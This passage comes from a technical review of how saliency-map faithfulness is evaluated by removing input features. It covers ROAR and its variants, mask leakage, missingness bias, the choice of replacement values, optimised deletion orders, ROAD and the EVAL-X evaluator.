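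Recomputing also doesn't help when the original model relies on the worse of two features. In the earlier two-feature example, the first round is the same as ordinary ROAR, which ranks the wrong map higher. The second round removes the remaining feature in either case, so it can't correct the ranking.

Madsen and colleagues checked their procedure on the ROAR paper's artificial 16-feature dataset, using the weights of a linear model as the map. Recursive ROAR produced the same curve as the correct order of removal, while ordinary ROAR did worse. The correct order here removes the four informative features first. But a linear model can also use uninformative features, as in the earlier three-feature example, and a faithful map should show this. The check therefore supports Recursive ROAR more as a test of informativeness than of reliance.

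*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) describes a related weakness. Two images from different classes might differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second, and hardly at all in the third. Either of the first two pixels is enough to tell the images apart, so accuracy doesn't fall until both are removed. One map may rank the first pixel highest and another map the second pixel, but ROAR gives both maps the same score.

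Their alternative fades all the pixels at the same time by shifting each image slightly in the direction opposite to its map. Before retraining, a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) makes the result look more like a normal image. Cai and colleagues object that using a generator means losing precise control over what the test changes.

### Parts with negative scores

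Many saliency methods give negative scores to parts of the input that count against the class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring parts first, so it removes the negative ones last. Cai and colleagues blame this order of removal for the poor ROAR scores of Integrated Gradients and similar methods.

Suppose a collection has 100 photographs of each of ten animals. A dark coat appears in all the cow photographs, in half of the sheep photographs, and nowhere else. The network treats a dark coat as evidence for "cow". In a cow photograph, the coat gets a high score and ROAR removes it. In a sheep photograph, the coat counts against "sheep", gets a negative score, and stays. The removal raises the share of visible dark coats that belong to sheep from one third to 100%, so a new network can learn that a dark coat means "sheep". The information a dark coat gives about whether the animal is a sheep rises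 from 0.06 bits to 0.19 bits, even though the maps were correct throughout.

Cai and colleagues prove that if a feature is mainly evidence for one class but also occurs in another, removing the highest-scoring parts of each image first increases the information the feature carries about the other class. The proof assumes that the removal takes the feature out of every image of the first class. It doesn't show how much of the accuracy in a real test comes from this effect.

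A part of an image can get a negative score in a saliency map even if it raises the model's raw score for the right class. Suppose that in a photo of a sheep, the raw scores for "sheep" and "cow" are equal without a certain patch of grass, so each has a probability of 50%. The grass raises the raw score for "sheep" by 1 and the one for "cow" by 2. After softmax, the probability of "sheep" falls from 50% to 27%, so a correct map for that probability gives the grass a negative score. Negative scores in the middle of an object therefore don't prove that a map is bad.

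In their retraining tests on three small collections, Cai and colleagues kept either the top tenth of the pixels or the bottom tenth (ROAR with 90% removal). These are the new networks' accuracies, in percent:

| Ranking | MNIST: top / bottom | CIFAR-10: top / bottom | STL10: top / bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.62 | 63.34 | 60.19 |
| Gradient | 94.38 / 88.93 | 72.58 / 74.05 | 60.42 / 62.16 |
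| SmoothGrad | 97.34 / 89.30 | 83.45 / 84.16 | 62.71 / 65.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 98.99 / 97.02 | 83.86 / 79.54 | 71.99 / 60.66 |

In every case, both ends of the ranking are more useful than a random tenth. We would expect this if strong evidence gets large scores of both signs and the pixels in the middle matter little. MNIST is an extreme case, because its digits are white on black. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the whole background a score of zero, so all the negative scores fall on the strokes of the digit. ROAR removes the strokes with positive scores, then the background, and leaves the other strokes until last, so it is unsurprising that new networks can still classify the digits.

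With plain gradients, a negative value means that making the pixel brighter would lower the class score. This may be true of the most important pixel on a black sheep, so ranking pixels by signed gradient can place important ones low. The original gradient maps avoided this problem by using absolute values, but Hooker and colleagues tested gradients with their signs.

The obvious remedy is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores, a variant Cai and colleagues call |ROAR|. In their illustration with Integrated Gradients, it brought accuracy 6% below that of random removal. Hooker and colleagues had already run nearly the same experiment by squaring the scores, which gives the same ranking. The squared base maps did slightly better than random removal. For Guided Backprop, squaring lowered accuracy by 8.43 points with 90% of the pixels removed.

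The two results agree fairly well. The signs of the attributions can explain why the base methods scored worse than chance, which is another reason to doubt ROAR's poor rating of them. But signs explain little of SmoothGrad-Squared's success, which, when applied to Guided Backprop, lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 55 points.

Cai and colleagues still prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels. They argue that |ROAR| remains sensitive to redundancy because a redundant pixel may score near zero and so not be removed. They also suggest reading both tests together, since a good map's top pixels should be more useful than its bottom ones. In the table, Integrated Gradients passes on all three datasets, while gradients and SmoothGrad fail on both photograph datasets.

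One argument for keeping the top pixels is that Integrated Gradients then comes first, as its theory predicts. This is weak support, because if we trusted the theory enough to judge a benchmark by it, we would hardly need the benchmark.

### The shape of the mask

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, while the base methods remove scattered pixels. Song and colleagues tested how much the shape of the mask alone matters. Using CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, they compared removing random pixels with removing a single random rectangle of the same area. Neither method uses a saliency map. The table shows the accuracy of new networks, in percent.

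| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| Random rectangle | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

A network loses almost no information when a pixel is missing among intact neighbours, because the neighbours have nearly the same colour, but a missing rectangle can hide a bird's whole head. With 90% of the pixels removed, a rectangle lowers accuracy by 57 points more than scattered pixels do. On ImageNet, the gap between random removal and SmoothGrad-Squared with gradients was 52 points. These two figures come from different photographs, so we can't subtract one from the other. But random pixels are clearly too easy a baseline for a method whose masks are compact, so ROAR tests should also include random rectangles.

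Song and colleagues also approached the problem from information theory. They asked what happens to the score if someone alters a finished map by a fixed rule, without looking at the image, its label or the network. Let $X$ be the image and $A$ the map. Let $Z$ stand for the network together with the saliency method, and let $\tilde A$ be the altered map. The data processing inequality then gives

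$$I(Z; \tilde A \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X).$$

The right-hand side is how much information the map contains about the network and the method when we already know the image. We condition on the image because the map also depends on it. The inequality means that no such rule can add information about the network, so any improvement in the ROAR score must have another source.

They prove with two pixels that this can happen. Each pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is the value of the first pixel. The map ranks the first pixel higher in half of the cases and the second pixel higher in the other half, depending on $Z$:

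$$A = (2,1) \text{ if } Z = 1, \qquad A = (1,2) \text{ if } Z = 2.$$

ROAR sets the top-ranked pixel to 0. The first pixel survives in half of the cases, and the best new model is right 75% of the time. If we replace each map by $(A_1 + A_2,\; A_1 + A_2 - \varepsilon)$ for a small $\varepsilon > 0$, every map becomes $(3, 3-\varepsilon)$, because $A_1 + A_2$ is always 3. The maps then contain no information about $Z$. ROAR now always removes the first pixel, and accuracy falls to 50%, which counts as a better score even though the maps have lost all their information about the model.

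This example shows only that such a case is possible. The rule doesn't use the label, but it happens to favour the one pixel that determines the label, and finding such a rule for photographs would take luck or inside knowledge. Song and colleagues therefore tried two ordinary ways of smoothing a map. A Gaussian blur mixes each score with its neighbours' scores, and max-pooling replaces each score with the highest in the 3 by 3 square around it. They tested nine maps and baselines on CUB-200, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with 10, 30 and 50% of the pixels removed, which made 81 comparisons for each kind of smoothing.

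The blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons, and max-pooling improved it in 74. These counts show only the direction of the change, which was sometimes small. The effect was strongest on CUB-200. The results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive, probably because its maps are already blurry.

Even when no smoothing was applied, methods with smoother masks scored better. Smoothness here means low total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring positions in a mask. Across the three datasets and three levels of removal, a linear fit on total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in accuracy. Each fit covers only a handful of methods, so the exact percentages don't mean much. The smoother methods might also be more faithful, which could explain their better scores.

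The smoothing results are open to a similar reply. A map can lose information and still become more accurate. The average of ten thermometer readings contains no more information than the readings themselves, but it is usually closer to the true temperature than any one of them. If neighbouring pixels matter about equally to a network and the scores are noisy, blurring may make the map more accurate, so a better score after blurring does not prove that ROAR made a mistake. The random rectangles are better evidence of a mistake because they contain no information about the network.

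Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, had noticed earlier that smoothing a map can improve its score. Their method adds noise to the input and searches for the parts that must stay clear for the network to keep its output. In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse than Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps. They suspected that smoothness was the reason, smoothed their own maps, and got about the same score as the other two. They still concluded that all these methods find important features, and had shown only that the small differences between the methods' scores could come from smoothing.

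Mask shape can make a map look better than it is, whereas redundancy and negative scores mostly make a good map look worse. Mask shape is therefore the main reason to be careful with a low accuracy after retraining. Kim and colleagues' method adds broad structure before fine detail, so its maps may well be smoother than those of its rivals, and this may partly explain its lead in ROAR. Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation next to the ROAR score, and don't advise against using ROAR. They note that their evidence comes from images and may not carry over to text or graphs.

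### Masks that reveal the class

Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, and ROAR covers it with grey. A new network can then solve the task by looking for the grey patch, so accuracy stays at 100% and the map gets the worst possible score even though it is correct. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) use this example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* to introduce what they call class information leakage.

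They split the information that a new network can use into three terms:

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

$C$ is the class, $M$ is the mask, and $x'$ is the altered image. The first term on the right is the information the altered image gives about the class beyond what the mask gives, and ROAR ought to measure this. The second term is the information the mask gives by itself. The third is the information the mask would add if we already had the altered image. If the covered pixels are all the same grey, we can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and the mask's information counts in full. In the left-or-right example, the first term is zero and the second is 1 bit.

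To measure the effect, Rong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 masks alone, with no pixel values. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, these networks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. The researchers also trained a small network to detect which pixels had been replaced with a constant colour, and it made almost no mistakes. So a ROAR test on such images may largely measure how recognisable the masks' outlines are.

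Text has the same problem. Madsen and colleagues describe a map that marks "bad" in negative reviews but not in positive ones. After masking, "bad" remains only in positive reviews and reveals the label, just as the dark coat revealed the sheep. They saw signs of this with RoBERTa on bAbI-3, where performance rose slightly after they removed 60% of the words, even though removing information should not make a task easier. They compute their maps for the correct label because they didn't want a method's score to depend on how often the model is wrong, but this choice makes such leaks more likely.

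Madsen and colleagues add that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more. This is a fair point about a single curve in a test that removes the top-ranked words, but it is less reassuring when we compare methods, because a method whose masks leak little can rank above a better one whose masks leak a lot. In a test that keeps the top-ranked parts, high accuracy counts in a method's favor, so leakage makes the method look better. Part of the 83.45% accuracy that SmoothGrad reached on CIFAR-10 in Cai and colleagues' version may have come from the shape of the masks.

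### Filling in the gaps

Rong and colleagues tried to hide the mask by filling each gap with a plausible colour. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

Where missing pixels touch, their equations depend on one another, so a computer solves them together. Adding a little random noise keeps a network from recognising filled-in pixels by their exact averages. Rong and colleagues call this method noisy linear imputation. Their detector made far more mistakes on images filled in this way, but it still found some of the gaps.

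They then compared eight saliency methods on CIFAR-10 in tests that removed either the most or the least important pixels first, with and without retraining. Removing the least important pixels first amounts to keeping the top-ranked ones. The table shows the rank correlation between pairs of tests, where 1 means the two tests rank the methods in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

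| Tests compared | Constant colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels are replaced with a constant colour, the ranking of methods depends on which pixels are removed first. SmoothGrad ranked worst of the four versions of Integrated Gradients when the most important pixels were removed first, and best when the least important were. Leakage would produce this pattern, because a new network does well on masks that reveal the class, whichever pixels are removed. When the gaps were filled in instead, SmoothGrad ranked best and VarGrad worst in both tests, so changing the replacement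 value reversed part of the ranking.

Since retraining now made little difference to the ranking, Rong and colleagues proposed leaving it out. Their test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills in the removed pixels by noisy linear imputation and runs the original network on the resulting images. Testing one saliency method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR. They also trained over 1,000 models on the larger photographs in Food101 and report that the results support their CIFAR-10 findings.

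Cai and colleagues object to this remedy. They argue that a fair test should remove a pixel by setting it to the baseline that the saliency method used, because otherwise the scores have no clear meaning. Replacing the pixel with a neighbour's colour represents its absence differently. With most baselines, a test can't both use that baseline and hide the mask.

Agreement between tests is also limited evidence that they are right, because they may share a fault. Song and colleagues repeated their smoothing experiment with ROAD and found the same preference as in ROAR. Max-pooling improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the Gaussian blur in 78. ROAD fills gaps by averaging nearby pixels, which may contribute to this preference. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between adjacent pixels is 0.89, so averaging restores a single missing pixel almost perfectly, but it can't restore a larger feature,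 such as a bird's eye, from the feathers around it. Scattered masks therefore remove very little information, which gives compact masks an even clearer advantage.

Both problems are simpler to solve in tabular data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) averages each column's scores over all the training rows, then blanks the same top-ranked columns in every row before retraining. The mask can't reveal the class because it is the same for every row, and table columns have no spatial shape. But the test scores only the average ranking, so it can't show whether the map for any one row is correct.

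Redundancy between features can also affect the score. Adult Income, one of the datasets in *AGOP-IxG*, has a separate column for each category, such as an occupation, with a 1 if the category applies and a 0 if it doesn't. If the test blanks one of these columns, a new model can infer the missing value from the others.

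## Whether the original model can be tested on altered inputs

The simplest way to avoid the side effects of retraining is to run the removal test on the original network. But the altered images differ from those the network was trained on, and this distribution shift helped reduce the accuracy of Hooker and colleagues' original ResNet-50 to 0.5% on images where retrained networks reached 63.53%. If a network fails this badly on altered images, its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it handles normal ones.

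### The case for leaving the model alone

A fixed network applies the same function to a photograph and to an altered copy of it. Suppose someone paints a black sheep's coat grey in the copy and changes nothing else. If the network's confidence in "cow" is 0.90 on the original and 0.30 on the copy, the grey paint caused the drop.

Hase and colleagues defend the same-model test. They argue that we cannot ask of a single trained model, as Hooker and colleagues had, whether lost information or distribution shift caused the fall in performance. The network might have kept its output if its training images had included grey patches, but it would then have been a different network. The high accuracy of retrained networks is likewise a fact about those other networks. Sarpong and Commey also consider it an advantage that the deletion test is "entirely model-internal" and needs no human annotations.

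The defence is correct, but painting the coat grey both removes the dark wool and adds a grey shape. The two changes together caused the fall in confidence, while a saliency map attributes it to the wool alone. We can try to separate their effects without training anything, by replacing the dark wool with white wool, grass or a blur. If the confidence falls every time, the loss of the dark wool is the more likely explanation.

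### A token that the model has never seen

Hase and colleagues still think that unfamiliar inputs are a problem, but for a different reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model has learned to treat as evidence, not the random seed (which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples) or the model prior (the tendencies a network has before it sees any data). The training data constrain the output much less on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so the seed and the prior influence it more. Hase and colleagues call the resulting explanations "socially misaligned", a term borrowed from Jacovi and Goldberg, because they communicate something other than what people think they do.

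Their example is a sentiment classifier for single words. Someone trains BERT, a widely used language model, on a dictionary of positive and negative words, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with a mask token. Since each input is a single word, the altered input is always just the mask token. The dictionary doesn't contain this token, so every explanation depends on an output that the model could not have learned from the data.

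Suppose three such models, trained from different seeds, all give "excellent" a 95% probability of being positive and "terrible" a 95% probability of being negative. They differ only in their output for the mask token.

| Probability of "positive" for the mask token | Importance of "excellent" | Importance of "terrible" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

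The models agree on both words, yet the second appears to make almost no use of "excellent". Each number describes its model accurately, so the example doesn't refute the defence, but the rows differ because of something nobody wanted to measure.

The two scores in each row add up to 0.90, so an average over equal numbers of such positive and negative words would be the same for all three models. This kind of error can cancel out in a benchmark with balanced inputs, but not for a judge who has one decision and one explanation.

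Hase and colleagues did not measure how much the seed and the prior contribute to real explanations, and leave this to future work. They did find that removal scores often get worse when a model has also trained on masked texts. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, they searched at random for the words whose removal lowers the model's confidence most. The best sets of words lowered it by 55.78 points in ordinary models and by 31.62 points in models that had trained on masked texts. They take this as evidence that unfamiliar inputs inflate the scores. By their own argument, however, a model trained on masked texts is a different model and may rely on different words.

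### Five ways to remove a word

If unfamiliarity is the problem, some replacements should cause less of it than others. Hase and colleagues compared five for text:

- putting a mask token in place of the word;
- keeping the word in place but setting the attention mask so that no other position reads it;
- deleting the word and closing the gap;
- replacing the word's numerical code with zeros;
- letting a language model fill the gap with plausible words and averaging the predictions over several fillings (marginalising).

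They trained BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds on each of two datasets, SNLI (sentence pairs) and SST-2 (sentences from film reviews). They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of each text and recorded how far accuracy fell. Because they chose which words to remove without regard to what replaced them, they could attribute differences in accuracy to the replacement. They treated a smaller fall as a sign that the altered texts were less unfamiliar to the model.

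The mask token and the attention mask did best. The table shows the largest accuracy lead, in percentage points, that the better of the two had over the third-best method.

| Model and dataset | Largest lead |
|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 1.61 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 5.48 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 2.42 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 4.72 |

Some methods did much worse. With BERT on SST-2, using zeros was up to 10.45 points behind using the mask token. Marginalising was often more than 10 points behind the best method.

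The mask token probably does well because both models were pretrained on general text with some words masked. Deleting a word shifts the position of every word after it, which the attention mask avoids. The poor result for marginalising is surprising, since its texts look the most natural. One reason may be that a plausible filling can add evidence for the wrong label, for instance if the language model completes "The film was" with "terrible". Hase and colleagues also took a majority vote over ten random maskings of each text for the other four methods, but used only one masking for marginalising because it is slow. Ten maskings together leave more of the text visible than one, so some of the gap probably comes from the vote.

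### Black patches and crossword puzzles

Images have no mask token, and the side effects of a replacement can be much larger. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and checked how a ResNet-50 classified the altered images. It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches they removed. When they blacked out a random half of every photograph, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. They call this effect missingness bias.

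The order of removal mattered less than it should have. The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions were unrelated to the part still visible.

This problem differs from the one with the lone mask token. A network that classifies a grid of black squares as a crossword is probably applying something it learned, since ImageNet contains crosswords. If so, its response to black patches comes from training rather than from the random seed, and averaging over many seeds would not remove it.

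Jain and colleagues then checked whether a removal test could still be used to identify a good map. They used LIME and compared four sets of maps for each network: maps from the network itself, from one with the same design trained from another seed, from one with a different design, and random maps. They removed the top-ranked patches and counted how many predictions stayed the same.

For the ResNet, all four sets did about equally well, including the random ones. Because LIME also blacks out patches to compute its scores, we can't tell from this result whether the test failed to detect good maps or the maps were bad. The maps were certainly unstable. When Jain and colleagues filled the removed patches with eight different colours in turn, the resulting maps were hardly more similar to one another than random maps would be.

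The other network was a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a list, with a code for the position of each. Leaving a patch off the list removes it. With patches missing, the vision transformer still labelled the flatworm a flatworm or, at worst, a sea slug. In the removal test, its predictions changed fastest when patches were removed in the order given by its own maps, and next fastest with the maps of a second vision transformer trained from another seed. Using the ResNet's maps or random maps had little effect.

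The test distinguished one network's map from that of another network with the same design and training data, which is some of the best evidence for same-model tests. Nothing in ROAR's design would favour the right map here, because freshly trained networks are no more closely related to one of the two original networks than to the other.

The result has limits. LIME made the vision transformer's maps by dropping patches, and the test also dropped patches, which favored those maps. The only evidence that a vision transformer trained on complete lists of patches can handle shorter ones is that its predictions remain sensible. Dropping patches isn't possible for convolutional networks such as the ResNet, which need a full grid of pixels. Jain and colleagues conclude that retraining matters for convolutional networks but is unnecessary for vision transformers when one drops patches.

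### How the replacement value changes the ranking

A benchmark's ranking of saliency methods can change with the value that replaces the deleted pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran the deletion test on a ResNet50 with more than 15 saliency methods and over 2,000 images. They varied only the replacement, using 11 kinds that included black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking changed so much that they consider deletion unreliable for comparing saliency methods. They found the same with a vision transformer when they replaced pixels in the input instead of dropping patches.

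Some of the disagreement between ways of altering inputs has nothing to do with unfamiliar inputs, because it also occurs in a plain weighted sum. Take $f(x) = x_1 + 3x_2$ at the point $(5, 1)$, where the output is 8. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 5, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 3, so $x_1$ should rank first. If we instead add random noise between 0 and 1, the output changes by ½ on average for $x_1$ and by 1½ for $x_2$, so $x_2$ should rank first. In general, the best order depends on weight times value when we use zeros, and only on the weights when we add noise. Zeros therefore favour methods such as Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, while noise favours the plain gradient.

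Picard and colleagues state the second result for the deletion score itself, but their proof has a sign error. Noise between 0 and 1 raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so reversing the gradient's order gives the lowest deletion score. The result holds in the example if we measure the size of the change and ignore its direction. Either way, zeros and noise lead to different rankings for the same simple model. A weighted sum applies the same rule to every input, even unfamiliar ones, so the rankings differ because setting a feature to zero is a different intervention from adding noise to it.

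Picard and colleagues argue that insertion should not be preferred to deletion just because it gave a more stable ranking on the ResNet50. They used the network's internal features to measure how far each altered image was from the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images fairly close to it. Insertion starts from a blank or ruined picture, so it favours any method that quickly brings back something recognisable. Insertion's ranking could be stable because this preference is the same for every replacement.

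A good replacement should remove the information and leave the image looking normal to the network. None of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tested did both. When an image consisted only of the replacement, the network still predicted a class with high confidence in most cases.

Filling the removed region with generated scenery fails in another way. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map marks the snow and the test removes it, but the image generator fills the region with new snow because the rest of the image shows a dog in a snowy landscape. The network's confidence stays high, so the correct map gets a bad score.

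Picard and colleagues propose computing a replacement image for each network so that the inputs to the network's last layer are all close to zero. This gave a better balance than existing replacements. However, the computation makes the image neutral as a whole, and a piece of it pasted next to the dog in a real photo may not be neutral.

Larger patches may help more. In *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, Wang and Wang (2024) replaced random patches between 1 and 32 pixels wide with zeros. For the same total area, smaller patches made the prediction fall faster. Lost information is unlikely to be the reason, because when Song and colleagues retrained networks on images of birds, scattered pixels did far less damage than a single rectangle of the same area. The original network seems to be reacting to the speckled pattern that small patches create. Wang and Wang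 also found that the difference between using zeros and using a blur shrank as the patches grew.

They then scored eight saliency methods with patches 32 pixels wide. On ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the methods ranked in the same order whether the patches were replaced with zeros, the average colour or a blur. The rankings agreed less on AlexNet, an older network, where RISE rose from fifth with zeros to first with the average colour. Large patches don't eliminate distribution shift, since Jain and colleagues report missingness bias for several patch sizes. A test with 49 patches also can't check the fine detail in a map.

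### Searching for the best possible score

A deletion score depends only on the order in which a map ranks the parts. One can therefore ignore saliency methods and search for the order with the best score, which is what Wang and Wang did. For the fastest possible fall, the problem is

$$\min_{\tau} \sum_{k=0}^{t} f\big(x^{(\tau,k)}\big).$$

Here $\tau$ is an order of the $t$ patches, and $x^{(\tau,k)}$ is the image with the first $k$ patches in that order removed. With 49 patches there are about $6 \times 10^{62}$ orders, too many to try. Wang and Wang used simulated annealing. They swapped two patches in the order, kept the swap if the score improved and sometimes even if it got worse, and repeated this 5,000 times. In a check with 16 patches, the result came very close to a bound that no order can beat.

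The table compares the result with two saliency methods on ResNet-18. The score is the sum of the network's probabilities over all steps when the least important patches are removed first, minus the same sum when the most important patches are removed first. A higher score is better.

| Replacement | Order found by search | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 31.69 | 16.24 | 10.28 |
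| Average colour | 32.51 | 16.22 | 10.51 |
| Blur | 33.84 | 17.38 | 10.04 |

The search scored almost twice as high on this network as Grad-CAM, the best of the eight existing methods. The search used only the network's outputs.

If importance means only the effect of removal, the order found by search is the best map, and the only reason to use another is speed. Wang and Wang lean towards this view and call their result the "principled explanation" for the test. But they also see it as a warning. Every benchmark has some map that does best on it, and they ask of that map, "is that the desired explanation?"

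Wang and Wang's own results suggest that the ordinary deletion test is often unreliable. When the patches were small, searching for the removal order that lowered the prediction fastest tended to find patches whose removal broke up the picture. The patches this search ranked as least important still mattered, because removing them first also lowered the prediction quickly. Searching for the order that preserved the prediction longest gave better results, and removing its highest-ranked patches first did lower the prediction quickly. Wang and Wang therefore recommend removing the least important parts first, or using the difference between the two directions. They advise great care with the most common version, which removes the most important parts first.

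Random search also does well on text. Hase and colleagues tried random sets of words, using up to about 1,000 model runs per explanation, and kept the set with the best sufficiency score. This beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons. On SNLI, the model's confidence was 20.00 points lower with LIME's words than with the full text, but 1.54 points higher with the words found by random search. A few words can hardly contain more evidence than the whole text, so a score this good is suspicious.

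Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train a second network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores for a fixed vision transformer. Averaged over three replacements, their maps had a deletion area of 0.138, against 0.142 for the best earlier method. Three further optimisation steps on each image lowered this to 0.122. They warn that training on single pixels could produce maps that exploit weaknesses in the network under study. To prevent this, they rank whole regions, vary the grid at random and penalise isolated peaks. These precautions make sense only if a worse map can have a lower deletion score.

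Once a method optimises a score, that score is no longer independent evidence for the method. Comparing it with a method that did not optimise the score mainly shows the effect of the optimisation. Schinagl and colleagues therefore report other measures too, including how well their maps match the outlines of objects, although a close match shows only that the maps are plausible.

### What researchers use in 2026

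Despite these problems, recent papers on vision transformers and language models rely mainly on same-model tests. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) divides each image into 196 patches and sets them to zero one at a time. The score is the difference between the results of removing the most important patches first and removing the least important first, as Wang and Wang recommend. On ImageNet, Su and Luo's method scored 0.382 and its closest rival 0.369. On the most-important-first results alone, where lower is better, the rival did better, scoring 0.161 to their method's 0.165. Su and Luo call such scores indirect proxies.

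For language models that write long answers, researchers usually keep the answer fixed and ask how likely the model was to write it. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, use the score

$$F(x; y) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. They replace chosen words of the prompt with the token that normally marks the end of a text, and divide the resulting change in $F$ among those words. They are careful to say that a word supports or opposes the answer "under this reference". In removal tests on Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, their method had the lowest deletion score on 10 of 13 tasks. A fall in $F$ means that this exact wording has become less likely. The model might still give the same answer in other words.

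Yuan, Wang and colleagues (*Tracing the Evidence*, 2026) study models that reason about pictures and text together. They define a ranking as faithful if removing the higher-ranked parts makes the likelihood of the response fall faster. The removal test can't be wrong about faithfulness in this sense, because faithfulness is defined by the test's result. On one of their six benchmarks, their method had a deletion area of 0.180, against 0.204 for the next-best method (lower is better).

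Cost is probably a large part of the reason, since few laboratories could afford to retrain a model with billions of parameters as often as ROAR requires.

### What a removal score supports

A removal score measures how much one model's output changed when we replaced certain parts of one input with a certain value. To conclude that the model relied on those parts, we need to rule out that the replacement itself caused the change.

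A control helps with this. Suppose that blacking out the sheep's coat lowers the confidence in "cow" from 0.90 to 0.20, and that blacking out a piece of grass of the same size and shape lowers it to 0.65. Any black patch might lower the confidence by about 0.25, and the other 0.45 is specific to the coat. If altering the coat also lowers the confidence much more than altering the grass when we use a blur or the average colour, the network most likely relies on the coat. If it does so only when we use black, we have mainly learned how the network responds to black shapes.

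The reverse inference is weaker, because a second black sheep may keep the confidence high even if the network used the coat.

If one saliency method beats another in a removal test, the result applies to that model and the values used to replace the removed pixels. It is evidence that the method is more faithful if it still ranks higher with several other replacements, and whether the most or the least salient pixels are removed first, and if neither method optimised the score. These checks use the original network, so they require extra runs but no training.

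## Tests that adapt the model only partly

A removal test on the original network gives it inputs it was not trained to handle. Full retraining removes this distribution shift, but the test then measures different networks from the original. Several proposals fall between these two approaches by adapting a model to altered inputs only once, or by adapting only part of it. They differ in how much of the original model they keep.

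### A separate evaluator

EVAL-X keeps no part of the original model. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) designed it in *Have We Learned to Explain?* to detect a fault in methods such as L2X, which trains two networks together. A selector marks a few pixels in each image, and a predictor classifies the image from those pixels alone. On MNIST, L2X classified 96.0% of the handwritten digits correctly from one marked pixel out of 784. One pixel can't contain that much information about a digit, but the selector receives the whole image, so it can classify the digit itself and encode the class in the position of the pixel it marks.

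ROAR can't expose this, because a new network trained on the same masks learns the code too. EVAL-X instead trains one evaluator $q$ on images from which each pixel disappears with probability ½:

$$\max_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q\big(y \mid m(x, r);\, \eta\big)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the random mask, $m(x, r)$ is the masked image, and $\eta$ is the evaluator's weights. The masks are independent of the class, so the evaluator can't learn to infer the class from them. After training, the evaluator receives only the pixels that a saliency method marked, and its accuracy is the method's score. The same evaluator scores every method, so EVAL-X needs much less compute than ROAR.

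These are the MNIST accuracies in percent. INVASE also trains its selector and predictor together, and REAL-X is the alternative Jethani and colleagues propose.

| Method | With the method's own predictor | Under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X's accuracy falls to about that of always guessing the most common digit. REAL-X has an advantage here because its predictor trains on random masks, as the evaluator does. Two radiologists ranked REAL-X's maps of 50 chest X-rays first nearly every time, though this is only evidence that the maps are plausible.

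Jethani and colleagues describe a second fault of joint training. For example, a heart-injury marker in the blood might matter only because it determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk. The selector can leave this marker out, because its choice of scan or X-ray already signals to the predictor which case applies. On three artificial datasets with such a branching feature, REAL-X selected the feature every time, while the jointly trained methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. On one of these datasets, INVASE had a higher AUROC than REAL-X when each used its own predictor (0.803 against 0.782), but a lower one under EVAL-X (0.740 against 0.774).

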